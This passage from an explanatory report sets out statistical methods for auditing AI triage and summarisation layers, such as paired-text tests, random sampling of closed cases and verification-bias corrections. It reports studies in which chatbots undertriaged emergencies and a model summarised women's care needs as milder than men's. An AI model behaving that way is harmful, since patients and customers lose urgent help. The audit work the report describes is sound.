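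Instructions to avoid bias help somewhat. In the original study, they reduced bias in 67 percent of GPT-4o's biased cases, according to UCSF CODEX.

### The ChatGPT Health test and its retest

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that began two days later and used 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, and some added an obstacle, such as poor insurance, or a remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. Three physicians had set the right level of urgency beforehand.

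In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent), the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital. This widely reported figure comes from only four cases, which describe an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the chatbot answered correctly all 128 times. It seems to have recognised familiar patterns more reliably than danger that depends on how an illness is developing.

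Irrelevant details sometimes changed the responses a great deal. When a patient wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions, but it appeared in none when the same message included normal laboratory results. A remark from a friend or relative changed the advice in borderline cases, from 3.3 percent of responses without a remark to 13.3 percent with one, but had no significant effect in clear cases.

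The test found no significant effect of race, but it could not rule one out. The chatbot undertriaged 17.0 percent of Black patients and 14.3 percent of white patients, giving them less urgent advice than they needed. The data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 8 percentage points lower for Black patients to 14 points higher. In the ketoacidosis case with test results, the chatbot made errors in four of eight responses for Black patients and one of eight for white patients, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 28 percent of the time if the 16 responses were independent (Fisher's exact test).

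In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then gave the same 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only one of the 16 versions, in which the patient was a white man and there was no remark or obstacle. They also varied how the patient wrote and how the model had to answer.

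| Patient's message | Form of answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original structured text | One of four letters, with explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's own style | One of four letters | 21% |

Every free-text error was advice to be seen soon, often the same day, which the judges scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers included advice to check something first and go to hospital if the result was bad, and 60 percent of all free-text answers attached a similar condition. A one-message test cannot score such advice fairly, because in real use the patient would reply. The fair comparison for these rates is also the one error that ChatGPT Health made on the same four messages, not the original 52 percent.

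Changing the answer format affects models differently. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), switching from letters to free text raised the accuracy of one small open model by 17 points and lowered that of a larger one by 10. If one component of a triage layer writes sensible advice and another turns it into a category, the second can wrongly close the case, so an auditor has to test the whole chain in the format the firm uses.

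Newer models still differ in how often they undertriage. Of 50 high-risk breathing questions, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven, according to *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026).

### Nurses' errors and AI support

Human triage is biased too. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, describes an audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 American emergency departments, which compared the urgency level assigned on arrival with the care each patient needed. Staff set the urgency too low for 3.3 percent of patients and too high for 28.9 percent. They set it too low for Black patients about 19 percent more often than for white patients. They put only about two thirds of the people who needed a life-saving intervention into the most urgent group.

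AI support can improve on this. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool that suggests an urgency level to the nurse. With the tool, nurses were better at identifying patients who would need intensive care, surgery or admission, and patients spent less time in the department. Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the result. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a later economic evaluation, lists three of Taylor's co-authors as staff of Danaher Diagnostics, part of the group that sells the tool.

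Taylor's result applies only partly to complaint desks. The tool is not a language model, and a nurse sees every patient and can overrule it. If the tool underrates a woman who says only that she feels "off", the nurse can still see that she is grey and sweating. When a triage layer closes a case by itself, no person sees the case and can catch the mistake. An average improvement can also leave the gap between groups as wide as before.

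There is almost no evidence on whether triage tools serve real patients equally. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a decade of research and found four studies with real patients. All four tested rule-based tools, whose undertriage rates ranged from 2 to 17 percent. None compared accuracy by sex, age, ethnicity or any other social characteristic, although two had collected enough data to do so. Most of what researchers know about bias in AI triage therefore comes from written cases, in which every patient explains their symptoms completely.

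### The paired-text test

A firm can run the same kind of experiment on its own triage layer. The firm needs real cases, two versions of each, and access to the system as customers use it.

1. **Choose the cases.** Take serious cases on which reviewers with the full record have agreed, and include plenty of borderline ones, because clear cases seldom move. Leave out cases where the characteristic really matters, such as a pregnancy in a test that swaps the patient's sex.
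2. **Write the second version.** Change one thing, such as the fluency of the English or the customer's name, and keep every fact, date and amount.
3. **Check the facts.** Ask someone who hasn't seen the layer's answers to compare the versions. When a physician did this for Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 8 of the 60 rewrites turned out to have changed the content or the apparent urgency.
4. **Run each version several times.** Use the live prompt, threshold and account data, and start a new conversation each time. *Same Facts, Different Updates* describes how a model's medical allocations can depend on whether it sees both versions together or separately.
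5. **Rerun the originals.** This shows how often the layer changes its mind with no change in the text.
6. **Compare the escalation rates** case by case, and calculate the uncertainty.

Franc and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, used a similar design to separate inconsistency caused by the model's randomness from inconsistency caused by differences in its instructions. They ran each of 391 simulated patients through nine prompts, ten times per prompt, for a total of 35,190 triages. The repeated runs measured how much the results varied when the prompt stayed the same. A firm that ran each version of a message only once could not separate the effect of the wording from the model's randomness.

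For the calculation, let dᵢ be the escalation rate of the changed version of case i minus that of its original. With n cases, the estimated effect is the average of the dᵢ, and its 95 percent confidence interval is approximately

average d ± 1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the dᵢ.

Suppose a tester takes a representative sample of 200 of the example desk's 680 serious cases from less fluent writers, has each rewritten in fluent English, and runs each version through the layer five times. The layer escalates the originals 59 percent of the time and the fluent versions 71 percent of the time, an average difference of 12 points. If s is 40 points, the interval is 12 ± 5.5, or about 6 to 18 points.

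Wording therefore explains about 12 points of the 27-point gap in recall between the two groups. The rest must have other causes, perhaps the kinds of problem each group brings or facts that the less fluent writers left out and the rewriting could not supply. Better language handling would help only with the part of the gap that wording explains.

Five runs of one message share whatever is peculiar about it, so the 2,000 runs are not independent. Treating them as independent is a common mistake that would shrink the interval to 8 to 16 points and make the estimate look too precise. To bring the margin down to 4 points, the tester would need about 380 cases. Running the same 200 more often would help much less.

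When each version gets only one run, the tester can count the pairs that changed. In one of the comparisons by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 32 of 720 pairs were right only with the new format and 13 only with the old one. The difference is (32 − 13) / 720, or 2.6 percentage points. McNemar's test, which checks whether 32 against 13 is further from an even split than chance would usually produce, gives p = 0.007. This p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 720 pairs came from only 60 cases, six models and two runs.

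Testers also have to allow for the number of comparisons. If a firm tests 20 characteristics that have no effect, on average one will look significant at the usual 5 percent level. The firm should decide beforehand which comparisons matter, apply a stricter standard when there are many, and publish the confidence interval for each. A test with 30 cases may find no significant difference only because it is too small to detect one.

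The paired-text test cannot detect people who gave up before writing. It also depends on how realistic the second version is, and an AI imitating hesitant English may produce a caricature. Rewriting real messages from less fluent customers into fluent English partly avoids this problem, because at least one message in each pair is genuine.

### How intermediaries reword a grievance

Reviewers often read a summary of what the customer said, written by a call-centre agent, a manager or now an AI. The summary may describe a different problem from the one the customer reported.

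Lynn Mather and Barbara Yngvesson analysed this process in *Language, Audience, and the Transformation of Disputes*, published alongside the 1981 papers on naming, blaming and claiming. They argued that a dispute changes as other people take part in it. Rephrasing restates the dispute in terms that a particular audience, such as a judge, can understand and act on. This usually narrows the dispute by fitting the events into an established category, so that a routine procedure can deal with them. A dispute can also expand when someone stretches the existing categories or proposes a new one to cover a grievance that did not fit.

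Narrowing a problem is often useful, as when a court divides a couple's savings instead of trying to rule on 20 years of marriage, but it also determines which facts will matter. Suppose a woman writes to her bank that she can't get into her late mother's account, that the funeral director wants to be paid on Friday, and that two members of staff hung up on her. If the triage layer files this as "account access", the label is accurate but omits the deadline, the bereavement and the complaint about staff. A password-reset link would then count as a correct answer.

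The choice of category can also protect the organisation. For *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), Edelman, Erlanger and Lande interviewed the people who handled discrimination complaints inside American employers. These handlers tended to treat civil rights law as a general standard of fairness and good management. They often recast a claim of discrimination as a personality clash or poor supervision, and tried to restore smooth working relations.

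This helped some employees, because a handler could act on treatment that was unfair but not illegal, and could often do so faster than a court. But if a manager passes over six Black employees for promotion and the firm records six personality clashes, nobody who reads the file will see a pattern. Employees bring few discrimination grievances, and they bring those despite considerable discouragement, so the firm would lose track of what these few complaints were about.

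An AI summariser applies the firm's chosen categories and instructions to every case. If its list includes "workplace conflict" but not "discrimination", it will repeat the handlers' error even though it has no colleague to protect. An auditor should therefore read the category list and consider which complaints the firm would rather not see labelled accurately.

### AI summaries of care records

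Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether language models summarise care records differently depending on the person's gender. He took the records of 617 older people receiving social care from a London council, made a copy of each with the gender swapped, and had the models summarise both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries.

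Google's Gemma model described men's physical and mental health needs more often and more directly than women's. In one pair of summaries based on the same record, the man was described as having a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility, while the woman was described as "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often for men. Meta's Llama 3 showed no comparable gender difference, so AI summaries do not inevitably have this fault.

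Both are open models from 2024. Rickman did not measure whether the summaries changed the care anyone received, but councils allocate care by need, and a social worker with a long list might reasonably put the man first. This kind of error is hard to find by checking facts one at a time, because neither summary has to contain a false statement.

### Testing whether a summary makes a case look milder

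A firm can measure the effect of its AI's summaries by comparing how serious the same case looks in the summary and in the customer's full original words. It draws a random set of cases, removes names and case numbers, and gives the two versions of each case to different reviewers, since remembering one version would affect the rating of the other. Reviewers score severity on a fixed scale and say whether the case needs a person, without knowing what the triage layer decided.

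Two reviewers will sometimes disagree even about the same text. The firm should therefore also have a second reviewer rate each original, and compare the disagreement between the two reviewers with the disagreement between ratings of originals and summaries. If summaries only add noise, about as many cases will look worse in the summary as look better.

Suppose reviewers rate 200 cases this way and judge 16 serious from the original but not from the summary, and 4 serious from the summary but not from the original. Using the summaries lowers the number of cases rated serious by 12, or 6 percent of the sample, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 10 percent. McNemar's test gives p = 0.01. The firm should then repeat the comparison by group, because an average loss of 6 points could be 2 points for fluent writers and 14 for everyone else.

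The reviewers should also read the 16 cases closely. In each original, they can mark the words that made the case serious and check whether the summary kept, changed or dropped them. If the summaries regularly drop deadlines or threats of self-harm, the firm can require a field for each. If they turn "he refused to serve me because I'm Black" into "customer reports poor service", the firm can require the summary to quote the accusation.

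Showing the original beside the summary is an easy safeguard, but a busy reviewer may read only the summary. For short messages, the firm may do better to show only the original.

### Complaints that AI helps people write

Many customers also use AI to reword their problems. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimates that language models had helped produce about 18 percent of the text in US consumer finance complaints by late 2024. The share was about 20 percent in areas with less formal education, compared with 17 percent in areas with more. This pattern is unusual for a new technology and suggests that some people use AI to make up for a disadvantage in writing.

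There is some evidence that complaints written with AI help do better. In *Large Language Models Can Enhance Persuasion Through Linguistic Feature Alignment*, Shin and Kim ran an AI-text detector on more than 820,000 complaints to the CFPB and found that those probably written with AI help were more likely to win relief from the company. Detectors make mistakes, and people who use AI may also be more persistent or have better evidence, so Shin and Kim also ran experiments. In these, too, AI assistance made messages more persuasive. It is less certain how much AI assistance sways a bank's trained complaint staff or an AI layer.

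Repeating the work with today's tools will be difficult because both studies used complaint narratives, which the CFPB stopped publishing in August 2026.

If AI help raised recall for the example desk's less fluent customers to 86 percent, it would close the gap between the groups. People who don't use the tools would not benefit, and their plain messages might look weaker beside a growing number of polished ones. An AI draft can also narrow a grievance, as a lawyer might, or add a legal claim that the customer doesn't understand and can't support.

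Firms may respond by discounting complaints that look machine-written, especially when credit repair companies send them in bulk. This would penalise customers who needed help with writing, as well as those a detector wrongly flagged as using AI. Grouping near-identical complaints and checking the account behind each would deal with bulk filing more fairly. The firm can also add an AI-drafted version of each message to its paired-text test. If the layer escalates that version more often than the customer's own words, with the same facts in both, then AI drafting is raising a complaint's chance of escalation.

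## Sampling closed cases to estimate what was missed

A paired-text test starts from cases that people already know are serious, so it can't show how many serious cases a layer closes in ordinary use. To estimate that number, people have to judge cases the layer closed. Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem, because doctors usually order the definitive test for a disease only after a cheaper screening test comes back abnormal.

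### Verification bias in medical tests

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a scan used to screen 500 people for cancer. A biopsy settles whether a patient has the disease, but few patients with normal scans get one.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
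| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

A researcher who counted only the patients with biopsies would conclude that the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 91 percent. But the count excludes 360 patients with normal scans and only 25 with abnormal ones, so it omits most of the cancers that the scan missed. This error is called verification bias.

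The researchers Begg and Greenes devised the usual correction. It applies the rates found among the patients who had the definitive test to everyone with the same screening result:

recall = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂)

Here n₁ is the number of people who screened positive, and p₁ is the share of those verified who have the disease. n₂ and p₂ are the same quantities for people who screened negative. In the example, n₁p₁ is 100 × 50/75, or about 67 cancers, and n₂p₂ is 400 × 5/40, or 50 cancers. The scan's sensitivity is therefore 67/117, or 57 percent.

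The correction is valid only if the data are "missing at random", meaning that among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are as likely to have cancer as those who did not. If doctors biopsied the 40 patients with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms, the formula would overstate the number of missed cancers.

A complaint desk can easily break this assumption. Suppose staff review 400 of the example desk's closed cases because the customers insist, and judge 40 of them serious. Applying that 10 percent rate to all 96,000 closed cases gives 9,600 misses, twenty times the true number. Customers with serious problems are more likely to insist, so the reviewed cases are not representative of the rest.

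Researchers often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26 percent of which had unrecognised verification bias. Another review found the bias in 54 percent of 112 studies.

Even a valid correction can be very imprecise. In the scan example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77 to 87 percent. One study of a self-collected swab for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case among the women checked would have lowered it to 70 percent. Auditors of a good triage layer face the same difficulty because it has few misses.

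### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave a closely related difficulty its name in machine learning. In the paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant will fail to return for trial only if the judge releases them, so nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes running into the problem while advising a company that made small loans. When the AI would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, the company could tell from the repayment record who was right, but it had no such record when the AI would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, because that loan was never made.

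Statistical corrections for selective labels require that decisions depend only on information in the file and that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. A loan officer who notices something in an interview and doesn't write it down violates the first condition. The second rarely holds, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), because the people whom experts confidently refuse never appear in the labelled data.

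When decision-makers use unrecorded information, analysts can generally estimate only a range. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing an AI with human decision-makers. With one group of people to compare against, the range's width is proportional to the share of cases that they refused and the AI would have accepted. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gives exact estimates only under stronger assumptions, including that labels are missing at random.

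A firm with a triage layer is in a much better position than a court because it can reopen a closed complaint and have someone read it, whereas a court can't release defendants at random to see who absconds. If the firm picks complaints at random, both conditions hold by design, because the selection ignores what is in the file and every closed case could be chosen. The firm only needs to have kept the records.

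But the firm still has to read closed cases. As the example desk showed, the firm can't determine the number of misses from escalated cases alone, and *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no calculation on such data can put a useful upper limit on that number.

### How to draw and judge the sample

An audit sample is a set of closed cases chosen by a known random rule and judged by people. A firm can do the whole audit in nine steps.

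1. **Define a serious case in writing.** Include borderline examples. The reviewers of escalated cases must use the same definition, since recall combines counts from both groups.
2. **Fix the list of closed cases.** Cover a set period and include abandoned chats and calls. Check that the list and the escalated cases add up to the number received.
3. **Draw at random.** Have a computer pick from the list, and record its settings so that someone else can reproduce the draw. Choose the sample size beforehand, because a team that can stop whenever it likes may stop when the result looks good.
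4. **Hide the AI's verdict.** Remove its score, category and summary. Mix in some escalated cases too, since reviewers who know that the AI closed everything in front of them will expect to find nothing.
5. **Have two people judge each case.** They should work separately and see the full record, including the account data.
6. **Settle disagreements.** A third, more senior person decides. Keep the original verdicts, because frequent disagreement means that the definition needs work.
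7. **Estimate the misses and recall,** with an interval for each.
8. **Act.** Help the customers whose cases turned out to be serious, then look for the reason the layer closed them.
9. **Repeat with a fresh sample.** Do this on a schedule and after every change to the layer.

A fresh sample matters because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if nobody used the audit labels to design the system under test. Suppose a firm finds six serious cases in a sample, rewrites its rules to catch them and reruns the same sample. The layer will escalate all six, but the firm will have learned very little about cases outside the sample.

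### The example desk's estimate

The example desk samples 1,200 of its 96,000 closed cases, and reviewers judge six of them serious. That is 0.5 percent of the sample, which gives an estimated 480 misses among all closed cases. Reviewers have already read all 4,000 escalated cases and found 1,600 serious ones, so estimated recall is 1,600 / (1,600 + 480), or 77 percent. This is the Begg and Greenes formula again, with p₁ equal to 40 percent and p₂ equal to 0.5 percent.

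The sample contained only six serious cases, and another could easily have contained three or ten. The 95 percent interval runs from about 176 to 1,045 misses, which puts recall between about 60 and 90 percent. The upper end is the largest number of misses at which a sample would still contain six or fewer serious cases 2.5 percent of the time, and the lower end is the smallest number at which it would contain six or more 2.5 percent of the time. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 97 to 863, which understates how many serious cases could have been missed.

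If the layer and its caseload stay the same, the desk can pool its monthly samples. The table assumes that reviewers keep finding serious cases at the same rate.

| Samples pooled | Cases read | Serious | Misses per month (95% interval) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1,200 | 6 | 176 to 1,045 | 60% to 90% |
| Four months | 4,800 | 24 | 308 to 714 | 69% to 84% |
| One year | 14,400 | 72 | 375 to 605 | 73% to 81% |

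If the first sample had contained no serious cases, the desk still could not have concluded that it had missed none. If a share p of closed cases are serious, the chance that n random cases include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when n × p is about 3, so an auditor who finds none in n cases can be 95 percent confident that the true share is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the desk's sample of 1,200, the limit is 0.25 percent, which allows up to about 240 misses and a recall as low as 87 percent.

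The rule also helps a small firm decide how many cases to read. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that finding no serious cases in 299 limits the serious share to 1 percent, and finding none in 59 limits it to 5 percent. At the example desk, a 1 percent share would still mean 960 misses and a recall of 63 percent.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have used this check for years. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the case. Software picks out the likely ones, and lawyers read only those. An elusion test takes a random sample of the unread documents to estimate elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant.

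The standard sample in early practice was 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion with 95 percent confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a later "odd fixation" on this number. On the example desk's 96,000 cases, a 2-point margin is 1,920 cases, four times the estimated number of misses. That margin assumes the worst case, in which half the unread documents are relevant. If elusion is 0.5 percent, the actual margin is about 0.3 points, or still about 270 cases.

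*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that quoting such a margin implies that recall is equally precise. Recall is less precise because it measures the misses against a much smaller total. Low elusion can be misleading for the same reason. The desk misses almost a quarter of its serious cases, yet its elusion is only 0.5 percent. If it closed every contact it received, its elusion would still be only 2.1 percent.

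### Below-the-line testing in banks

Banks run software that flags transactions for possible money laundering, and staff investigate those above a threshold. Below-the-line testing checks a sample of transactions just below the threshold. If many turn out to be suspicious, the threshold is too high. The Hong Kong banking regulator's report *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (HKMA, 2024) includes below-the-line testing among the methods banks commonly use to adjust their thresholds.

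U.S. Bank ran such tests from 2007 until April 2012. It had capped the number of alerts its system could produce, which let it employ fewer investigators. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, bank staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of half the transactions reviewed in the past year's tests had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank ended the tests instead.

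FinCEN assessed a $185 million penalty for this and other failures. The bank later reviewed part of the period and filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that the limits on alerts had hidden. The test had worked, but the people responsible for the thresholds could also cancel it. A firm can reduce this risk by sending audit results to someone outside the team that runs the triage layer.

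One Hong Kong bank's system resembles an AI triage layer more closely. A machine learning model gives each alert a risk score, staff review the high-risk alerts, and the model closes the low-risk ones. HKMA reports that the bank checks a sample of the closed alerts and tracks the percentage closed wrongly.

American regulators currently demand less. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, a federal bank regulator, announces new guidance on testing models, which replaces the 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems. The guidance is not binding and excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it sets no standard for a bank that uses a language model to close complaints.

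U.S. Bank's 50 percent came from a sample just under the line, where suspicious transactions are presumably most common. The share was probably far lower further down, so the figure can't be applied to all the transactions the bank ignored. To estimate a total, an auditor has to sample the lower transactions as well.

### Weighting the sample by AI score

Suppose the example desk samples more heavily where it expects to find misses. It takes 600 of the 6,000 closed cases nearest the threshold and 600 of the other 90,000. Reviewers find 30 serious cases in the first sample and one in the second. The desk estimates the misses in each group separately and adds the two estimates.

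| Closed cases | Number | Sampled | Serious | Estimated misses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the threshold | 6,000 | 600 | 30 | 300 | 53 |
| All others | 90,000 | 600 | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 96,000 | 1,200 | 31 | 450 | 159 |

Reviewers read as many cases as before but find 31 serious ones instead of six, so the desk can help about five times as many customers. The estimate of total misses improves much less. Its standard error, which is how much the estimate would typically vary from draw to draw, falls from about 196 to 159. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from one case that the AI had confidently dismissed and that represents 150 others like it in the estimate.

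If the desk read all 6,000 cases near the threshold, ten times as many, the standard error of the total would fall only to 150. Moving some reviews from these cases to the rest would reduce it more, to about 144 with about 320 cases from near the threshold and 880 from the rest. To estimate how many serious cases there are, a desk would do better to use most of its reviews on cases the AI was sure about, even though the area near the threshold is the better place to find serious cases.

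The weighted sample is most misleading when the single case doesn't turn up. If there are 150 misses among the 90,000, a sample of 600 will contain none of them 37 percent of the time. The desk would then estimate 300 misses in total, and the usual formula would give a standard error of zero for the larger group, as though it were certain to contain no misses. The rule of three is more realistic, because it allows for up to 450 misses among the 90,000 even when a sample of 600 contains none.

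Estimates of how often AI models fail show the same instability. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests methods that make a model's failures more common, label 1,024 outputs and then weight the results to recover the original failure rate. The weighted estimates were far too low when the labelled failures included few of the kinds that occur in the original model. They could also be far too high when a rare failure appeared once and accounted for the whole estimate.

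### Why a targeted search cannot replace a random sample

Software can also rank closed cases by something other than the layer's own score. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes ranking rejected and accepted job applicants by how much their sex, race and age affected their score. The software changes those details to match the favoured group, scores the applicant again and measures the difference. A rejected applicant counts as harmed if the system would have advanced them after this change.

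Barach had no access to a real hiring system, so the main test used US census records. A simple model predicted who earned more than $50,000, and predicting a high income counted as advancing a candidate. About 132 of the 14,653 decisions, or 0.9 percent, involved harmed candidates.

| Share of harmed candidates found | Decisions reviewed in ranked order |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 55% | 5% |
| 80% | 34% |
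| 90% | 54% |

Reviewing the top 5 percent of decisions, about 730, would reveal around 73 harmed candidates, while the same number of random reviews would reveal about eight. This would save a lot of work for a team that wants to correct unfair rejections. But the remaining harmed candidates are spread much more thinly over the other 95 percent of decisions. The team would have to review about a third of all decisions to find 80 percent of the harmed candidates, and more than half to find 90 percent.

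The result is also weaker than it looks, because the test that ranks the decisions also determines which candidates count as harmed. Software could list every harmed candidate by that definition without human review. The experiment doesn't show how many unfair rejections a person would find near the top of the ranking. The test can't detect harm from causes the software doesn't examine, such as a parsing error that deletes someone's work history. Barach acknowledges that the method misses the influence of characteristics it isn't given.

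Reviewers who see only the top of the list don't know how it compares with the rest. If they assumed that the 73 harmed candidates they found were the only ones, they would count just over half the true number. If they treated the top 5 percent as typical and multiplied by 20, they would get 1,460, eleven times the true number. They could learn which figure was closer only by randomly sampling the decisions further down.

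The two methods work well together. A firm can review the top of a ranked list, count the serious cases there exactly, and draw a random sample from everything below. It should report the results separately, because a rise in cases found may only mean that the ranking has improved.

### Combining AI labels with human ones

Human reviews are expensive, while a second AI can label all 96,000 closed cases cheaply. Its labels will contain errors, but people can measure those errors on a random sample and subtract them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach and showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals with it. The estimate for an average, which *PERRY* (2025) also sets out, becomes the following when applied to misses:

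misses = A + N × (h − a) / n

Here A is the number of closed cases the AI labels serious, N is the total number of closed cases, and n is the number of cases in the sample that people read. In that sample, people label h cases serious and the AI labels a. The second term corrects the AI's count for its average error.

Suppose the desk tries two AIs on its closed cases and checks each against the same 1,200 human labels, six of them serious.

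| | AI with few false alarms | AI with more false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled serious, of 96,000 | 480 | 960 |
| Labelled serious, of the 1,200 | 6 | 12 |
| Of those, truly serious | 5 | 5 |
| Serious cases missed in the 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated misses by the layer | 480 | 480 |
| Standard error | 113 | 226 |

Both AIs lead to the same estimate, but only the more careful one makes it more precise. The human labels alone give a standard error of 196, and adding the other AI's labels increases it. When serious cases are this rare, an AI's labels help only if it makes fewer mistakes in the sample than there are serious cases. The more careful AI makes two mistakes and the other makes eight. The less careful AI's false-alarm rate is 0.6 percent, far lower than the 5 percent at which Hall and Thompson measured their AI auditors.

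*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the AI's labels by a weight that depends on how useful they are, where 0 ignores the AI and 1 gives the original method. For the AI with more false alarms, a weight of about 0.42 would reduce the standard error to 158. But the desk would have to estimate the weight from six serious cases, so the real gain is uncertain. The theory behind these intervals also assumes a reasonably large sample, and six serious cases may be too few.

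*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) models the AI judge's recall and false-alarm rate directly, within limits on how bad they can be. When human labels were scarce, this gave steadier estimates than existing methods but introduced a small bias.

All of these methods need a random sample labelled by people, so OpenAI's random 5 percent sample, which goes to another AI, would not be enough. If people check only the cases that the AI flags, they will correct its false alarms but not its misses. If they see the AI's labels before giving their own, they may copy its mistakes, which would shrink the correction towards zero.

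### Mistakes by reviewers

The desk's estimate assumes that its reviewers are right. Because so few closed cases are serious, even a low rate of false alarms among reviewers would distort the result. If they wrongly called one in 200 harmless cases serious, they would add about six false cases to the six real ones. The estimate would double to 960 misses, and recall would appear to be 63 percent instead of 77. Preventing this takes little work, since a senior colleague can carefully recheck the dozen cases that reviewers called serious.

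Overlooked cases are harder to correct, because nobody returns to a case that both reviewers thought harmless. Wolfe's results on rare targets suggest that reviewers might recognise only 70 percent of serious cases. If so, six found in the sample imply about 686 misses in all. The desk can measure the recognition rate by planting known serious cases among the 1,200 and leaving them out of the count.

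Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend their upper limit on misses to imperfect reviewers, provided the auditor knows the minimum share of serious cases that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch at least 70 percent, the desk would divide its upper limit of 1,045 misses by 0.7 to get about 1,490. Recall could then be as low as 52 percent.

### Very rare harms

Random sampling works poorly for the rarest harms, which may also be the worst. Suppose ten of the 96,000 closed cases involve a threat to someone's life. A sample of 1,200 has only a 12 percent chance of including any of them. For a 95 percent chance, the desk would need to read almost 25,000 cases.

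Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that to reliably rule out m or more misses among N closed cases, an auditor must read a number of cases proportional to N/m, even when choosing each case based on what earlier ones contained. The proof assumes nothing about which cases are likely to be misses. An auditor who knows that life-threatening cases usually contain certain words can find those cases faster by searching for the words, but learns nothing from that search about life-threatening cases without them.

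A firm can test its layer on rare harms without waiting for real ones by writing realistic messages about threats to life, sending them through the live system and counting how many reach a person. If the layer escalates 59 out of 59, the rule of three puts its miss rate for such messages below about 5 percent. This estimate applies only to messages like the invented ones, so people who have handled real emergencies should help write them. No sample of closed cases will reveal harms that customers never reported.

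### Privacy and cost

An audit sample exposes private messages to people who would not otherwise have read them. Customers who write to a complaint desk probably expect that someone may read their messages, but people who confide in a chatbot may not. The intrusion is limited, since each of the desk's closed cases has a 1.25 percent chance of selection in a given month, though most of the people affected will have had no serious problem. The firm should tell users that it reads samples, remove names where it can, restrict access and delete the copies after the audit.

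Privacy protections can also weaken the estimate. Suppose customers can opt out of review, which makes 60 of the 1,200 sampled cases unreadable. Each sampled case represents 80 closed ones, so those 60 represent 4,800, anywhere from none to all of which could be serious. Replacing the unreadable cases with 60 readable ones would assume that customers who opt out have the same problems as everyone else, but people with the most sensitive problems may be the most likely to refuse. The firm should report how many cases were unreadable, and do the same for cases whose records it failed to keep.

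If a review costs $25, two reviews of 1,200 cases cost $60,000 a month. Reading every closed case once would cost $2.4 million. The random sample costs $10,000 for each of the six serious cases it finds, while the sample weighted towards the threshold costs about $1,900 for each. A firm that judges its audit by cases found will therefore be tempted to drop the random sample, even though it is the only part of the audit that can reveal what the AI confidently gets wrong.

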